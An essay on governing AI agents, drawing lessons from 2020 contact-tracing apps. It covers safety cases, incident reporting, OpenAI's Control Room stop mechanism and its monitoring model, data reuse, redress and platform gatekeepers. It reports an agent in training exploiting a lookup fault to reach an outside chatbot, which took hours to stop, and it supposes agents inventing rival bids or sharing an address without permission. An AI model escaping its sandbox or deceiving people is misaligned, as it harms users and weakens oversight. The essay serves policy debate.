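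OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are a goal, not yet a condition every model has met.

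Even a short safety case would have helped Japan's COCOA app. Its developers would have had to show evidence that Android phones displayed an alert after a risky encounter, and they had none because nobody had tested this.

California's law makes some of this public. TensorFeed, a technology news site, reports that developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies with revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. OpenAI published its version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might evade oversight.

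Developers covered by the California law must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both duties are for grave events, so they probably wouldn't cover a silent fault in an AI agent like the one that stopped COCOA's exposure warnings to about 8 million people for four months. Regulators could also require developers to report any fault that disables a safety function for a large share of users, even if no one is known to have been hurt.

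Outsiders also need to know which agent did what. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers, so that people and websites can recognise them, and that someone keep logs of their actions. A log could have shown whether the seller on Facebook Marketplace had given Muse permission to share her address, and the buyer would have known from an identifier that software was negotiating. Academic researchers also compile an AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents and their documented safety measures, but it relies largely on what developers disclose, so it cannot replace access to the systems.

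### Who can stop it, and how fast?

OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, but only on its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the mechanism as a central system connected to every research job that runs a model to produce output, including training, evaluation and data processing.

A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under test. If it finds something dangerous, it can send the job's ID to Control Room, and the computers running the model then reject the job's next request. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room breaks down, the computers reject requests by default.

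凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, adds that the default refusal covered all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models by November and that the company was extending it to other research. Customer services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down, so the 35-second limit does not apply to customers' agents, such as one halfway through buying a plane ticket.

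The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the job stopped after two and a half hours, which makes the 35 seconds negligible. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the slowest step for that one kind of failure.

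Refusing every action when the control system fails makes sense in research, where the result is a delayed experiment. It is harder to justify for agents that people rely on. An agent that stops suddenly may leave a flight booked and the hotel unbooked, or an electricity bill unpaid. Developers of consumer agents also need a slower stop that blocks new actions, finishes or reverses the current one, and tells the user what remains undone.

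Some outside bodies can order a halt. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the Office's enforcement powers kept their start date of 2 August 2026 when the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Norway's health institute stopped collecting data four days after its regulator's warning. Four days would be fast enough for an agent that collects too much data, but too slow for one that is sending money to the wrong people.

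METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers also commit to stopping deployment or development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections are in place. These commitments apply only to dangerous capabilities, so they would not cover an ordinary agent that leaks messages.

### What may its data be reused for?

Google's terms in 2020 allowed health authorities to use a tracing app's data only to respond to COVID-19. Agents have no comparable limit, although they can access far more data, including messages, purchases, calendars and bank balances.

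Data protection law is the main constraint. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The UK has recently loosened this rule. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the reforms give British organisations "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data for training AI.

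The new UK rules on automated decisions are stricter for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. A significant decision based even partly on such data cannot be fully automated without the person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. This restriction applies to decisions about a person and does not by itself stop a company from learning from that person's messages.

Safety monitoring creates a second set of records. OpenAI monitors its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company. After release, its investigators use AI agents and human reviewers to look for users who are planning attacks, and they see an advantage in combining information from several accounts. Supporters of the centralised apps made the same case for a central server, which carried the same danger. The police wanted TraceTogether's records because they were useful, and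 logs of what millions of people asked their agents to do would be even more useful.

The 2020 debate suggests a compromise in which a detailed log stays on the user's device, or in storage only the user can unlock, while the developer receives totals and the sessions its monitor has flagged. This would make it harder for the developer to find an attack spread across many accounts, so it suits household assistants better than models with advanced hacking skills. Whatever the design, Singapore's experience favours writing the permitted uses of the data into law before people sign up. The UK's data protection regulator told ministers in May that it plans a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on agents (ICO, 2026).

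### What can a wronged person do?

The UK has changed the law most directly on this point. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which British officials had thought did not cover the NHS app. The old article made fully automated decisions with serious effects unlawful unless an exception applied. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved. The ICO, as quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, calls this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

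An organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them give their side, have a human step in, and contest the outcome. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on these duties, says the human reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to all the data behind it. Random spot checks by the organisation do not count, because the person must be able to start the review.

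If the NHS app returned under these rules and Tom challenged his alert, he would first have to show that ten days at home without pay was a "similarly significant" effect, even though the alert was only advice. Ministers could decide by regulation that it was not. Even if he succeeded, the reviewer would have no record of the train journey to check. The organisation would have up to a month to respond, or three for a complex case, and his isolation would end well before that deadline.

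An agent's log could supply the missing evidence, but a review may still come too late. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may win a review after the employer has filled the post. When a decision would otherwise take effect at once, the useful remedy is to delay it so that the person can challenge it first. According to a summary on Mondaq, an ICO report on recruitment found that employers did not consistently ensure that candidates could challenge automated decisions, which the existing standard already requires.

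People harmed by somebody else's personal agent have the weakest position. If an agent negotiating for a seller invents a rival bid, the buyer may overpay by £50. That is unlikely to count as a significant decision under UK law, and California's Act gives the buyer no claim. The buyer could complain to the marketplace, or try to prove misrepresentation by a seller who may not know what the agent wrote. Nobody will go to court over small sums, so it would be more practical to make the developer refund losses below a set limit when the developer's own log shows the agent's mistake.

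### Gatekeepers in 2020 and now

Apple and Google could enforce their rules on contact tracing apps because they controlled the Bluetooth access that a reliable app needed, but nobody has comparable control over AI agents.

| Gatekeeper | What it can block | What it cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google in 2020 | Reliable Bluetooth tracing that broke their rules | Apps that did without their system and accepted poor detection |
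| Operating systems now | An agent's access to other apps, notifications and the screen | Agents that run on a remote server |
| App stores now | An agent's phone app | Agents that users reach through a website |
| Model developers now | Requests to models they run themselves | Copies of a model that others have downloaded |
| Companies that host or build on models now | Particular customers and uses | Customers who move to another host |

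Operating systems remain the strongest check on what an agent can see on a device. Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone but not on an iPhone because of differences between the two operating systems. A stricter default on Android would have protected every Android user, whatever Meta had built.

But Google now makes both Android and its own AI models, so a rule that blocks a competitor's agent on privacy grounds may also help Google's business. That conflict hardly arose in 2020, when neither Apple nor Google was selling a tracing app. The blocked NHS update already showed that someone independent should review such refusals, and the need is greater when the company refusing an app competes with its developer.

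Because control is spread so widely, rules have to cover several kinds of company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, businesses that offer AI to the public, and users to secure whatever systems they control. This division makes sense for security, but it could leave each company blaming the next, as COCOA's contractors did. The EU deals with part of this problem. As Mills notes, a business that turns a general-purpose agent into, for example, a recruitment tool takes on a provider's duties.

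### Caution or speed?

People draw opposite lessons from 2020 about when to release a new system. Those who put safeguards first can point to COCOA's untested update, Norway's collection of location data from people it could not alert, and Singapore's promise about police access. The Oxford team and others who stress speed point to the lives that earlier apps could have saved, and want governments to prepare the tools and rules between pandemics so they can release apps quickly.

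The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the most important checks were fast. The two-phone test that would have exposed COCOA's fault takes an afternoon. Legal protections took longer, but they could have been written before the pandemic, and Australia's parliament passed its law within a month of receiving the bill. The safeguard that did conflict with speed was proof of benefit, which Norway's regulator wanted when there were too few infections to provide it. The record therefore supports requiring complete tests and legal limits before release, and evidence of benefit afterwards, by a date set in advance.

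Starting on rules early does not guarantee that they will be ready in time. The European Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by the time of the update. The EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but companies did not have to postpone their products. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the postponement only gained time and left the Act too demanding. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also complain that the postponement only gained time.

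The argument for deploying tracing apps quickly to save lives does not apply to most commercial agents. Infections double while officials deliberate, but if a shopping agent arrives a month late, its users lose some convenience and its developer loses some revenue. Governments also had a reason to hurry people into using tracing apps because the apps mainly protected people other than their users. An agent mainly benefits its user and developer, while some of its mistakes harm people who never chose to use it, which is another reason for caution.

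Cyber defence is closer to the public health case. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help them fix weaknesses before attackers have equally strong tools. OpenAI sells AI tools for this work, but its reasoning holds if attackers are catching up. The argument supports early access for defenders more than a general release. OpenAI already limits some cyber capabilities to vetted experts through a programme called Daybreak. Health authorities could not have released a tracing app that way, because it needed as many users as possible.

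Commercial developers also face competition that health ministries did not, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI still paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

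Shared rules would reduce the penalty for waiting. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, notes that the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.
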